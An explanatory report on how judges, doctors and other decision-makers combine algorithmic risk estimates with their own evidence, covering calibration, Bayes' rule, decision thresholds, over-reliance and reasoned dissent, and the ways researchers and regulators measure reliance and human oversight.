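# How people decide with algorithmic probability estimates: over-reliance and reasoned dissent

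## What a probability estimate tells a decision-maker

A statistical model computes an algorithmic probability estimate from records of past cases. The estimate gives the chance that something is true of a new case, such as that a defendant will be arrested again before trial or that a chest X-ray shows a disease. In courts, hospitals and welfare offices, a judge, doctor or case worker usually weighs this number with whatever else they know about the case, then decides. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how well people do this, judging them by a standard from probability theory and decision theory.

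Suppose a judge in Sandoval County, New Mexico, is setting release conditions for a man charged with a felony. The file includes his result on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that 12 of the state's 13 judicial districts use. His score for new criminal activity is 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) checked the tool against 10,872 felony cases from two districts, including the judge's. They found that 79.7% of people with that score had no new arrest or charge while their case was open, and about 20% did.

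Her discretion is limited. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rule 5-401 NMRA* (2024) requires judges to impose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure the defendant's return to court and other people's safety. Criminal Legal News, in *New Mexico Supreme Court Revises Rules Governing Pretrial Release*, reported that district courts may not use a risk tool to choose between release and detention, only to help set the level of supervision. According to the News-Bulletin's *Court Report*, a local court column, conditions range from a promise to appear to high-level monitoring. So she has to decide whether a 20% chance of a new arrest justifies supervising this man or his promise is enough.

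### Probabilities, scores, flags and recommendations

The tool gave the judge a score of 3. Severson and colleagues later calculated the 20% by counting outcomes. People who work with risk tools may receive a probability, a score, a flag or a recommendation, and can easily mistake one for another.

A probability is the most informative of these if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability turn out positive. But a calibrated estimate can still be uninformative. About 20% of the New Mexico sample had a new arrest or charge, so a clerk who wrote "20%" on every file would be well calibrated but would tell the judge nothing about any particular defendant. A useful model must also distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored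 higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Severson and colleagues report AUCs of 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for violence. Calibration is also specific to a population. In their sample, 24% of defendants in the First District had a new arrest or charge, compared with 18% in the Thirteenth, so a percentage that is right for one district may be somewhat off in the other.

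A risk score puts people in order without stating how likely anything is. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research project, which publishes guidance on the tool, sets out the calculation. It draws on nine factors, among them age at arrest, a pending charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. Each factor carries points according to how strongly it goes with the outcome, and a conversion table turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest. The percentages behind those scores in New Mexico were these:

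| Score | Missed a court date | New arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 40.4% |

*Calculated from the success rates in Severson and colleagues.*

A score of 3 for missing court means a noticeably higher probability than a 3 for a new arrest. Moving from 4 to 5 on the court scale adds 13 percentage points to the probability, while moving from 5 to 6 adds almost nothing. Most people with the top score for new criminal activity had no new arrest or charge at all, which a judge could hardly guess from "6 out of 6". Severson and colleagues suggest that courts provide predicted probabilities alongside the scores.

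Verbal labels lose information in a similar way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reported probabilities on a slider with labels like those in radiology reports. "Very unlikely" covered 10% to 30%, so estimates of 11% and 29% shared a label, though the odds at 29% are more than three times as high.

A flag reduces risk to yes or no. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has one for violent arrest. In New Mexico, 12.7% of people with the flag had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 4.7% of those without it. A judge who read the flag as "this man will be violent" would be wrong about seven times in eight. The flag does identify a higher-risk group, but it doesn't show how high that group's risk is.

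A recommendation also proposes what to do. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* combines the two PSA scores in a grid to get a risk level, raises that level by one if the violence flag is present, and attaches a release recommendation to the result. Someone has to choose what goes in each cell. In its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, APPR asks local policy teams to align the grid with statutes and local policy and to consider available resources. The same scores can therefore lead to different conditions in different places, as Severson and colleagues point out. San Francisco, for instance, raises the supervision level for certain charges above what the scores alone would indicate. A recommendation thus combines an estimate of risk with a local view about what that risk justifies, and a judge may accept one and reject the other.

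### How far evidence should move a belief

All of these outputs are evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the belief before the evidence, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the outcome is true than if it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This follows from the textbook version of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the outcome as P(evidence | outcome) × P(outcome) / P(evidence). Dividing that expression by the same one for "no outcome" cancels P(evidence).

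Suppose a model screens for a disease that 1% of people have. It flags 90% of those who have the disease (its sensitivity, or "recall" in machine learning) and 9% of those who do not (its false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90/9, or 10. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, which means a flagged person has about a 9% chance of having the disease. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and the model flags 90 of them; 9,900 do not, and it flags 891 of those. So 90 of the 981 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

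The probability of disease after a flag depends mostly on the base rate here. If 20% of the people screened had the disease, the same flag would mean a 71% chance of disease. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe two ways of ignoring the base rate. One is to assume that disease and no disease are equally likely before the flag, which in this example gives 91%. The other is to mistake the chance of a flag given disease for the chance of disease given a flag, which gives 90%. Both answers are about ten times too high. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect and have reproduced it many times, at least to some extent.

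A calibrated probability needs different handling, because the base rate is already in it. A doctor who sees a calibrated 20% and marks it down because the disease is rare has counted the rarity twice. She should correct for the base rate only if the model comes from a population where the disease is more or less common than among her own patients. Say it gave 20% in a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease. The odds rose there from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. In a practice where only 2% have the disease, the same factor leads to about 4%. (This assumes that the findings behind the estimate are equally telling in both places, which they may not be.)

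The calculation can also be reversed to show how much a score changes the base-rate odds. In the New Mexico sample, the prior odds of a new arrest or charge were about 1 to 4. A score of 6 multiplied those odds by roughly 2.7, a score of 1 cut them by about two-thirds, and a score of 3 left them unchanged. The judge in Sandoval County has learnt from the tool that this man is an average case. That is useful if his charge sheet had alarmed her, but it gives her no reason to treat him differently from felony defendants in general.

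### When to move away from the number

Suppose the judge also learns that the man lost his place in a drug treatment programme last week. She estimates that, among people with a score of 3, such a loss is three times as common in those who are later arrested as in those who are not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds of arrest from 1:4 to 3:4 and the probability from 20% to about 43%. None of the PSA's nine factors concerns drug treatment, so the loss is private information, meaning relevant evidence that the judge has but the model doesn't use. If she kept her estimate at 20%, she would be ignoring that evidence.

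Suppose instead that she is worried about another charge, pending since the spring. It may be just as informative, with a likelihood ratio of 3 among defendants in general. But a pending charge is one of the seven factors in the score for new criminal activity, so its points are already included in the defendant's score. Her probability should stay at 20%. Raising it to 43% would count the charge twice, once through the tool and again through her own reading of the file.

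Much real evidence lies between these cases. People who drop out of treatment may also tend to have the sort of record that the PSA already scores, in which case the estimate already reflects part of what the dropout indicates. The judge's adjustment should depend on how much more common the fact is among people with the same estimate who go on to have the outcome than among those who do not. If that ratio is 1.5, she should move to about 27%. No one will have measured the ratio for her, so she has to guess. APPR publishes the PSA's factors, so she can at least check whether the fact is among them, which someone who does not know a model's inputs cannot do.

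Agarwal and colleagues give an example from radiology. An opacity on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but cancer becomes more probable if the patient has had no persistent cough. The model in their study, CheXpert, uses only the X-ray, and the researchers told participants this. A radiologist who knows from the patient's history that there was no persistent cough therefore has a reason to depart from the model's estimate. The opacity itself gives her a much weaker reason, because the model has processed the same image.

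They also write down the ways in which a person can get the combination wrong. In their model a person's final belief is

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's output) + d × log(odds on the person's own evidence)

Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, with b as the weight the person gives to the model's output and d as the weight she gives to her own evidence. Someone who follows Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1 and calculates the model's likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. A person shows automation bias if b is larger than d and automation neglect if b is smaller. For example, if a radiologist's own reading gives a probability of 20% and the model's output has a likelihood ratio of 6, Bayes' rule gives 60%. With b at one half and d at 1, she reaches only 38%.

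Another mistake is using the wrong likelihood ratio. A ratio of 6 may be correct for someone who has not looked at the X-ray but fall to 2 for a radiologist who has, because she and the model responded to the same shadow. Her estimate should then be 33%, but if she treats the model's output as independent evidence, she will still arrive at 60%. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, of which correlation neglect is an example, and report it among their participants. It can occur even when the weights are perfectly balanced, and telling people to trust the model more would not correct it.

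The question of when to depart from a formula goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules generally did at least as well. In a later meta-analysis of 67 studies from mental health, Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall, by 13% in the most stringent set. Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula makes it very probable that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but one learns that he has just broken his leg, Meehl thought one should drop the formula. In this report's terms, the broken leg is private information with an extreme likelihood ratio. Few facts about defendants or patients are so decisive, and a person who finds a weak or redundant fact can mistake it for a decisive one.

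### From a probability to a decision

Suppose the judge has settled on a probability. To choose, she still needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be. Call the cost of a false alarm F (supervising someone who would have stayed out of trouble) and the cost of a miss M (leaving unsupervised someone who goes on to a new arrest). Correct decisions cost nothing. With probability p of a new arrest, supervising has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not supervising has an expected cost of p × M. She should supervise when

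p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is her decision threshold. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. At that probability, both options have an expected loss of 0.8, from either a 20% chance of losing 4 or an 80% chance of losing 1. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if a miss is nine times as bad, it is 10%. Agarwal and colleagues use the same condition in odds form, where a person acts once the odds exceed F/M.

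So action can be justified at a low probability and unjustified at a fairly high one. If a miss is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold for testing is below 5%, and the patient with the flag and a 9% chance of disease should probably have a follow-up test. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and she should not. A judge who holds to the same four-to-one ratio is almost exactly indifferent about whether to supervise the man in Sandoval County. The margin of error around his score's percentage, roughly 19% to 22%, includes her threshold. Learning about the lost treatment place would settle her decision in favour of supervision.

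A colleague reviewing the same file might think a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, perhaps because she has seen people lose jobs over reporting requirements. Her threshold would then be 33%. Both judges accept the 20% estimate. If the news about the treatment programme moves both to 27%, the first judge will supervise him and the colleague will not, and neither has made a mistake about probability. If the local matrix recommends supervision at this level, her refusal is an override, a decision that departs from a recommendation, even though she doesn't dispute the estimate. Severson and colleagues allow for such differences when they ask officials in New Mexico to consider explicitly how far they tolerate each type of error. Too much caution leads to unnecessary detention, and too little leads to more missed hearings and more crime.

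The threshold rule simplifies by assuming that supervision prevents the harm. A risk estimate gives the probability of a new arrest, not whether supervision would lower it. Reporting requirements are a poor fit for a defendant at 40% whose behavior they wouldn't change, but may suit one at 15% who only needs someone to keep him in touch with the court. Past outcomes also depend on the conditions courts imposed. Courts had ordered supervision for 39% of the New Mexico sample, so the 20% partly reflects whatever effect that supervision had. A judge who departs from a recommendation for these reasons is not disputing the probability.

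### Over-reliance, under-reliance and reasoned dissent

A person using a model should arrive at the probability that follows from the model's evidence and her own, counting overlapping evidence once, and then apply her own threshold. Over-reliance is moving further towards the model's output than its evidence warrants, and under-reliance is not moving far enough. The judge who knows about the lost treatment place and still says 20% is over-relying, while the judge who knows only about the pending charge and says 43% is under-relying. Because 20% is wrong for the first judge and right for the second, an observer who sees only that a judge repeated the model's number cannot tell whether she relied on it too much.

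Researchers often use simpler definitions. The most common experimental measure of over-reliance, according to Mikhaylova and colleagues, is the share of cases in which people accepted an incorrect suggestion, and the matching measure of under-reliance is the share in which they rejected a correct one. These measures are reasonable when a model suggests "tumour" or "no tumour" and somebody can check, but they suit probabilities badly. If the police arrest the man in Sandoval County next month, that won't show that the 20% estimate was wrong or that the judge who accepted it relied on it too much, because the estimate implied that one in five such people would be arrested.

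Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that following a model about as often as it is right, another common goal, does not guarantee better decisions, because people also need to know *when* to follow it. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases and a person follows it in 80, but picks the 20 rejections at random. She will be right in about 64 of the cases where she follows it and about 4 of those where she does not, or about 68 in all, compared with 80 if she had accepted every suggestion.

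Reasoned dissent is disagreement with a model that rests on the person's own assessment of the case, even if that assessment is mistaken. The judge's 43% is reasoned dissent because she reached it by looking at the man's circumstances, even if she overrated what his lost treatment place shows or missed its overlap with his record. A judge who marks down every score because she dislikes computers in court also disagrees with the model, but she has not based her disagreement on an assessment of the man. The colleague with the 33% threshold, who accepts the 20% and declines to supervise, does not dissent from the estimate. If all three judges had departed from what the matrix proposed, a court register that lists only recommendations and decisions would record an override in each case.

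## How researchers measure reliance and independent judgment

A record of overrides leaves out the cases in which the person agreed with the model, and those are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a patient has pneumonia, and his doctor also writes down 70%. She may have studied the X-ray and his history and reached that figure on her own. She may have been thinking of 50% and changed her estimate after seeing the model's output. Or she may have copied the number without opening his file. Her entry is the same in all three cases, but the patient has had a full second opinion only in the first.

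Asking people how much they relied on a model gives only a rough measure of their reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was a moderate 0.43, and their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People's opinions of a model's advice can also differ from how much it influences them. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection authority CNIL, describes an experiment in which expert doctors rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whatever the label.

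### Answers before and after the model's estimate

In most experiments, participants answer a question alone, see the model's output and answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system and first used it to study advice from other people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this design or a version with more steps. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) also used this design, with profiles of defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read predictions from one or more AIs, with explanations, and answered both questions again.

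If the answers are probabilities, the researcher can calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first answer to the model's estimate that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's estimate − first answer)

If a doctor starts at 10%, the model gives 50%, and she ends at 30%, she has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points between her first estimate and the model's, so her weight on the model's estimate is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she does not move and 1 if she adopts the model's number.

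The same answers give a different weight in log-odds, the scale on which evidence adds up under Bayes' rule. Her odds go from 1:9 to 3:7, and the model's are 1:1. Their natural logarithms are −2.20, −0.85 and 0, so she moved 1.35 of the 2.20 between her first estimate and the model's, a weight of about 0.61. The halfway point on this scale is 25%, because odds of 1:3 are three times 1:9 and a third of 1:1. Both weights are valid, but weights from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same scale.

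Confidence ratings can't replace probability estimates, because a participant may be very confident that a defendant's risk is only 20%. Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that weaker evidence tends to lower people's confidence in a prediction without moving the prediction towards the base rate. They want experimenters to ask participants how likely the outcome is.

If a doctor's first answer and the model's estimate are both 70%, the weight is undefined, because the formula divides by the distance between them. When that distance is small, the weight can be very large. A participant who goes from 49% to 52% after seeing 50% gets a weight of 3. Researchers often drop such cases or cap the weights at 0 and 1, and so lose some of the agreements they would most like to understand.

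When a doctor and a model both estimate a 70% chance of pneumonia, whether the doctor should stay at 70% depends on whether the two estimates come from separate evidence. Suppose half of such patients have pneumonia. If the evidence is separate, each estimate reflects a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 49:9, or 84%. If both estimates rest on the same shadow on the same X-ray, she should stay at 70%. The weight of advice is undefined in both cases because the model's estimate equals her initial one.

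No single weight is right for every case. Suppose two doctors both start at 10% and then see a calibrated 50% from the model. The first knows only that 10% of patients where she works have the disease, so she should adopt the model's 50%, which is a weight of 1. The second works where 30% have it, but she lowered her estimate to 10% after an examination that isn't in the model's data. Her findings cut the odds from 3:7 to 1:9, roughly a quarter of what they were. If those findings don't overlap with the model's evidence, she should cut the model's 1:1 odds by the same factor, which gives about 21% and a weight of 0.26. If both doctors end at 30%, both have a weight of 0.5, but the first has under-relied on the model and the second has over-relied on it.

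Two doctors can have the same average reliance on a model but use it differently. If one moves halfway toward the model's estimate in every case, and another adopts the estimate in half her cases and ignores it in the rest, both average 0.5. The second may be using the model very well if she ignores it only when she has information that the model lacks.

Asking for a first answer may also change what people do. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their first guess. This would make them look more independent in the laboratory than they are at work, where many decision-makers see the model's output along with the file and never record an opinion beforehand. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict rearrest, either with the model's estimate in view from the start or after giving a first answer without it, and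 found no clear difference in accuracy. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that the best achievable score differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean that both used the model equally well. Tejeda and colleagues, whose work Schoeffer and colleagues discuss, built a statistical model of the participant's thinking to infer reliance without a first answer, and checked its predictions in experiments on classifying images.

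### Counting right and wrong changes of mind

With yes/no answers, researchers can count how often a change of mind was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where she was wrong at first and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which she held on, out of those where she was right at first and the model was wrong. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients in this way:

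| Her first answer | Model's answer | Patients | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the right answer in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12, holds on in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds on in 7, switches in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 10 |

*Invented figures.*

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. She ends with 79 correct diagnoses, compared with 70 on her own.

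Schemmer and colleagues leave out the patients on whom the clinician and the model agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether she relied on the model or on her own judgment. She accepted 13 of the model's 20 wrong answers, which the usual definition counts as 65% over-reliance. But in 10 of those 13 cases she had made the same mistake before she saw the model's answer, so she changed her answer to match the model's mistake in only three.

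The two ratios need to be read together, because a doctor who never changes her mind has a relative self-reliance of 100%, and one who always switches to the model's answer has a relative AI reliance of 100%. If a doctor switched at random whenever she and the model disagreed, her two ratios would add up to about 100%. Only a sum above 100% suggests she can tell when to switch.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was 86% accurate overall. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Among people who saw only the model's verdict, relative AI reliance (how often they switched when they should have) was 29.6%, and relative self-reliance (how often they kept their answer when they should have) was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure to mean that participants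 were good at recognising wrong advice. But these participants also switched 28.1% of the time when they should not have, almost as often as when they should have, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch. A second group also saw which words had influenced the model. They switched 38.9% of the time when they should have and 30.6% when they should not have, so they seem to have distinguished slightly between right and wrong advice.

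A rise in "appropriate reliance" can be misleading if the term means the share of cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice. If a model is right more often than not, people can raise that share simply by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not make participants measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

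All these counts require a known right answer, which hotel reviews and X-rays often have but a single estimate of risk does not. Researchers have also done little testing of the counts with professionals. Participants were mostly lay people in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and they found little research on whether the measures are valid across fields.

### Relying too much and relying at the wrong times

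The doctor in the table accepted 13 wrong answers from the model and rejected 8 right ones, so her main fault appears to be over-reliance. Yet if she had accepted every answer, she would have got 80 diagnoses right instead of 79, which suggests she relied on the model too little. Guo and colleagues noticed this contradiction in published experiments. They resolve it by comparing the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose, in each case, between the person's first answer and the model's.

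They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model. The doctor disagreed with the model 30 times and switched to its answer 15 times, so her reliance level is 50%. To judge whether that is too high or too low, we need to know how well she could have done. Suppose that in 15 of the 30 disagreements, the patient's history mattered and the model had not seen it. The doctor's first answer was right in 9 of those cases and the model's in 6. In the other 15, the model was right in 14 and the doctor in 1. The best policy is for her to keep her own answer in the first group and take the model's in the second, which gets 23 of the disagreements right and 83 patients right overall. Under this policy she would also follow the model in 15 of the 30 disagreements, so her reliance level would still be 50%.

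So her reliance level was exactly right, but she still lost four correct diagnoses by following the model on the wrong patients. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. A colleague who has the same first answers but always follows the model has a reliance level of 100%, twice the best level, and gets 80 diagnoses right. He loses three correct diagnoses, all to what they call reliance loss, so he makes fewer mistakes than she does even though he over-relies.

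The researcher calculates the best score a rational decision-maker could reach, both without restrictions and when forced to follow the model as often as the person did. Reliance loss is the gap between these two scores. Discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted score and the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two sources could add to the better one alone, which is three diagnoses here. The two losses call for different remedies. Telling the colleague how accurate the model is might help him, but the doctor needs to know which patients it gets wrong.

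Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations were making people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another reanalysed experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers, so researchers could learn little from it about whether people improve on a model.

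The method needs a first answer, with all the problems that brings, and it can't define reliance where the person and the model agree. Researchers also have to estimate the best achievable score. If every case is unique, as with written reviews, a researcher who takes the data at face value in effect compares people with someone who knows the answers. Grouping similar cases avoids that but makes the estimate too low. Guo and colleagues used the first approach for their main results and say the second supported the same conclusions. Their rational decision-maker also has to pick one of two answers, but with probabilities Bayes' rule often gives a third, as with the two opinions of 70% that together justify 84%.

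### Tests of the reasoning itself

Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that when nobody can check an answer, researchers should examine how people reached it. Researchers can try this with several tests, but a determined or lucky person can pass all of them without thinking independently.

One method is to plant errors. The experimenter replaces the model's output with a wrong one in a case where the truth is known, and sees whether the person accepts it. Researchers have done this with various groups, including radiologists and psychiatrists. A doctor who accepts a planted 5% probability of cancer for a patient with an obvious tumour cannot have made much use of the scan. Rejecting it is weaker evidence that she used the scan, because she may reject most outputs, or may have noticed only that 5% is unusually low for a cancer ward. Mixing planted errors with genuine outputs tests for the first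 possibility, because a doctor who rejects both equally often is not detecting errors.

Planted probabilities also have to be badly wrong. A doctor might notice if 20% were changed to 80%, but nobody could be expected to notice a change to 25%. Such large errors are easier to catch than most of the errors a good model makes, so people may do worse in practice than they do in the study.

Airports use a related method called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes the method and recommends it for keeping reviewers attentive. The method tests whether a screener spots an object, not how she weighs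 her evidence against a model's. The fictional weapons also can't hurt anyone, whereas a planted risk score in a real patient's file could, unless a colleague intercepts the decision.

Researchers can measure a displayed number's influence by varying it while keeping the case fixed. Suppose an experimenter gives the same file to two randomly chosen groups of doctors and shows one group 30% and the other 60%. If their average answers are 35% and 50%, a 30-point difference in the displayed number has produced a 15-point difference in their judgments. Random assignment makes this a sound measure of influence, and it requires neither a known right answer nor a judgment made before seeing the number. It does not show that the influence was excessive. A doctor who followed Bayes' rule would also give a higher answer after seeing 60%, and how much higher would depend on what information the model's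 estimate adds to her own.

A doctor could pass this test by writing 40% on every file, ignoring both the model's estimate and the patient. To detect this, the experimenter can reverse the test by keeping the model's estimate the same and changing a relevant fact in the file. A doctor who is judging the case should change her own estimate in response.

Comparison with a group that sees no estimate can help show how many people relied on a model and how many would have made the same decision without it. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors who see only a patient's file would treat the patient, compared with 75 of 100 who also see the model's estimate of 70%. The model then changed the decisions of about 35 doctors in the second group, or more if it also discouraged some from treating. Most of the other 40 who chose treatment would have done so anyway. The comparison doesn't show which of the 75 doctors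 were influenced by the model.

Software can also record how long a person spent on a case, which pages they opened and whether they opened them before the estimate appeared. These records are most useful for showing that someone did not review a case. A doctor who signs off in four seconds without opening the X-ray has not assessed it. An hour with the file open is much weaker evidence of a review, because the doctor may have been on the telephone or looking for reasons to agree. Anyone who knows that the software counts clicks can also open every page without reading it. Tsuchiya and Baba used a stricter check in their experiment, requiring participants to select the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted. Participants could still pass by reading the explanation without questioning it.

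Eye tracking adds detail by recording where a person looks and when. It can show, for example, whether a radiologist first looked at a shadow before or after the model's estimate appeared. It is a well-tested measure of gaze, but it doesn't show how people interpret what they see. Radiologists sometimes look straight at an abnormality and fail to report it, and someone seeking to confirm the model's estimate looks in the same places as someone forming their own judgment. Researchers have no accepted gaze pattern or reading time that identifies a judgment as independent.

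Written reasons seem to reveal the most about how people reached a judgment, but people can compose them afterwards. A doctor who copied a model's 70% estimate for pneumonia could easily list three findings that fit the diagnosis. EDPS suggests that organisations might require an explanation when a reviewer rejects an output. If they require one only then, agreeing is easier than disagreeing, and no reasons are recorded for the agreements that most need explaining.

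Reasons are more informative if the person writes them before she sees the estimate, or if they contain something the model could not have known. If she writes "He lost his treatment place last week, so 43% rather than 20%", a colleague can check whether he lost the place and argue about how much that should change the estimate. Her note still doesn't prove that this fact changed her estimate. To validate written reasons as a measure, researchers would have to show that they predict behaviour. For example, if a radiologist says that the absence of a persistent cough raised her estimate, her estimates in other cases should also depend on whether the patient has one.

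### What an override rate can show

Courts, clinics and welfare offices seldom run such tests. Often they can report only how frequently staff depart from the model. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers exercised their own judgment. The agreement rate alone can't resolve those doubts, because officers who examined every case carefully would still agree with a good system most of the time, and with a poor one if they overlooked the same things it did.

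How often a person overrides a model does not determine how good their decisions are, because that also depends on which recommendations they reject. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how wide the range of accuracy can be. If a model is right in 70% of yes/no cases and a person overrides it in 30%, the person may be right in anything from 40% to 100% of all cases. If the model is right in 90% and the person overrides it in 5%, the range is 85% to 95%, so evidence about outcomes is needed to tell whether the overrides reduce or improve accuracy.

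A low override rate sometimes reflects the workplace. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A high rate doesn't prove independent judgment either, because staff given a target for overrides could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

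The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls human oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions rather than being a formality, though it says this is not a legal interpretation. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS thinks the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions by itself and design its safeguards accordingly.

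In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on one such case, involving SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with credit scores. By Barot's account, a bank employee formally made each lending decision, but employees systematically relied on the score and never contested it. The court concluded that their involvement was not meaningful and that the score itself amounted to an automated decision, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts. So a complete absence of overrides can count against an organisation when other evidence also suggests that human involvement isn't meaningful. But having staff reject one score in twenty wouldn't necessarily have solved the banks' problem.

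Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, concerns what a reviewer can do. Barot summarises the Act as requiring that the reviewer can detect the system's errors, depart from its output or stop it, and that she is aware of biases such as excessive trust. An override rate does not measure any of those abilities. A reviewer who overrode nothing last month may have met no errors, or may have missed them all. Planting errors would come closer to testing whether she can detect them, provided someone also checks that she has the time to read the file and the authority to disagree.

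## Experiments on whether people use base rates

Psychologists have a more direct test of how people reason with evidence than planted errors or eye tracking. They give people a base rate and the error rates of a test or a witness, ask for a probability, and compare the answer with the one from Bayes' rule. Many people answer as if they had never seen the base rate. "Base-rate neglect" can refer to three different mistakes, so what this finding means for people who work with models depends on the kind of output they receive.

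### Three mistakes with one name

One mistake is to read a model's hit rate, the share of true cases that it flags, as the probability that a flagged case is positive. A doctor who did this in the earlier screening example would estimate a flagged patient's chance of disease at 90% instead of 9%.

Another error is applying a probability from one population to another with a different base rate, as when a family doctor accepts a specialist clinic's 20% estimate for a disease that is much rarer among her own patients.

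Finally, a person can neglect a statistic, such as a model's estimate, because the details of a case are more vivid. For example, a judge might see an estimate of 20%, read a frightening police report and put the risk at 70%, even though, among defendants with that estimate, such reports are just as common for those who stay out of trouble as for those who don't.

People who neglect base rates may over-rely on a model, like the doctor who misreads a hit rate, or under-rely on it, like the judge who goes by the police report. So an experiment showing that people neglect base rates doesn't, by itself, predict which error they will make.

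### Engineers, taxis and a medical test

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *What is Base rate neglect In Behavioral Economics?*, participants gave nearly the same answers whether they had been told that 70% of the pool were engineers or that 70% were lawyers.

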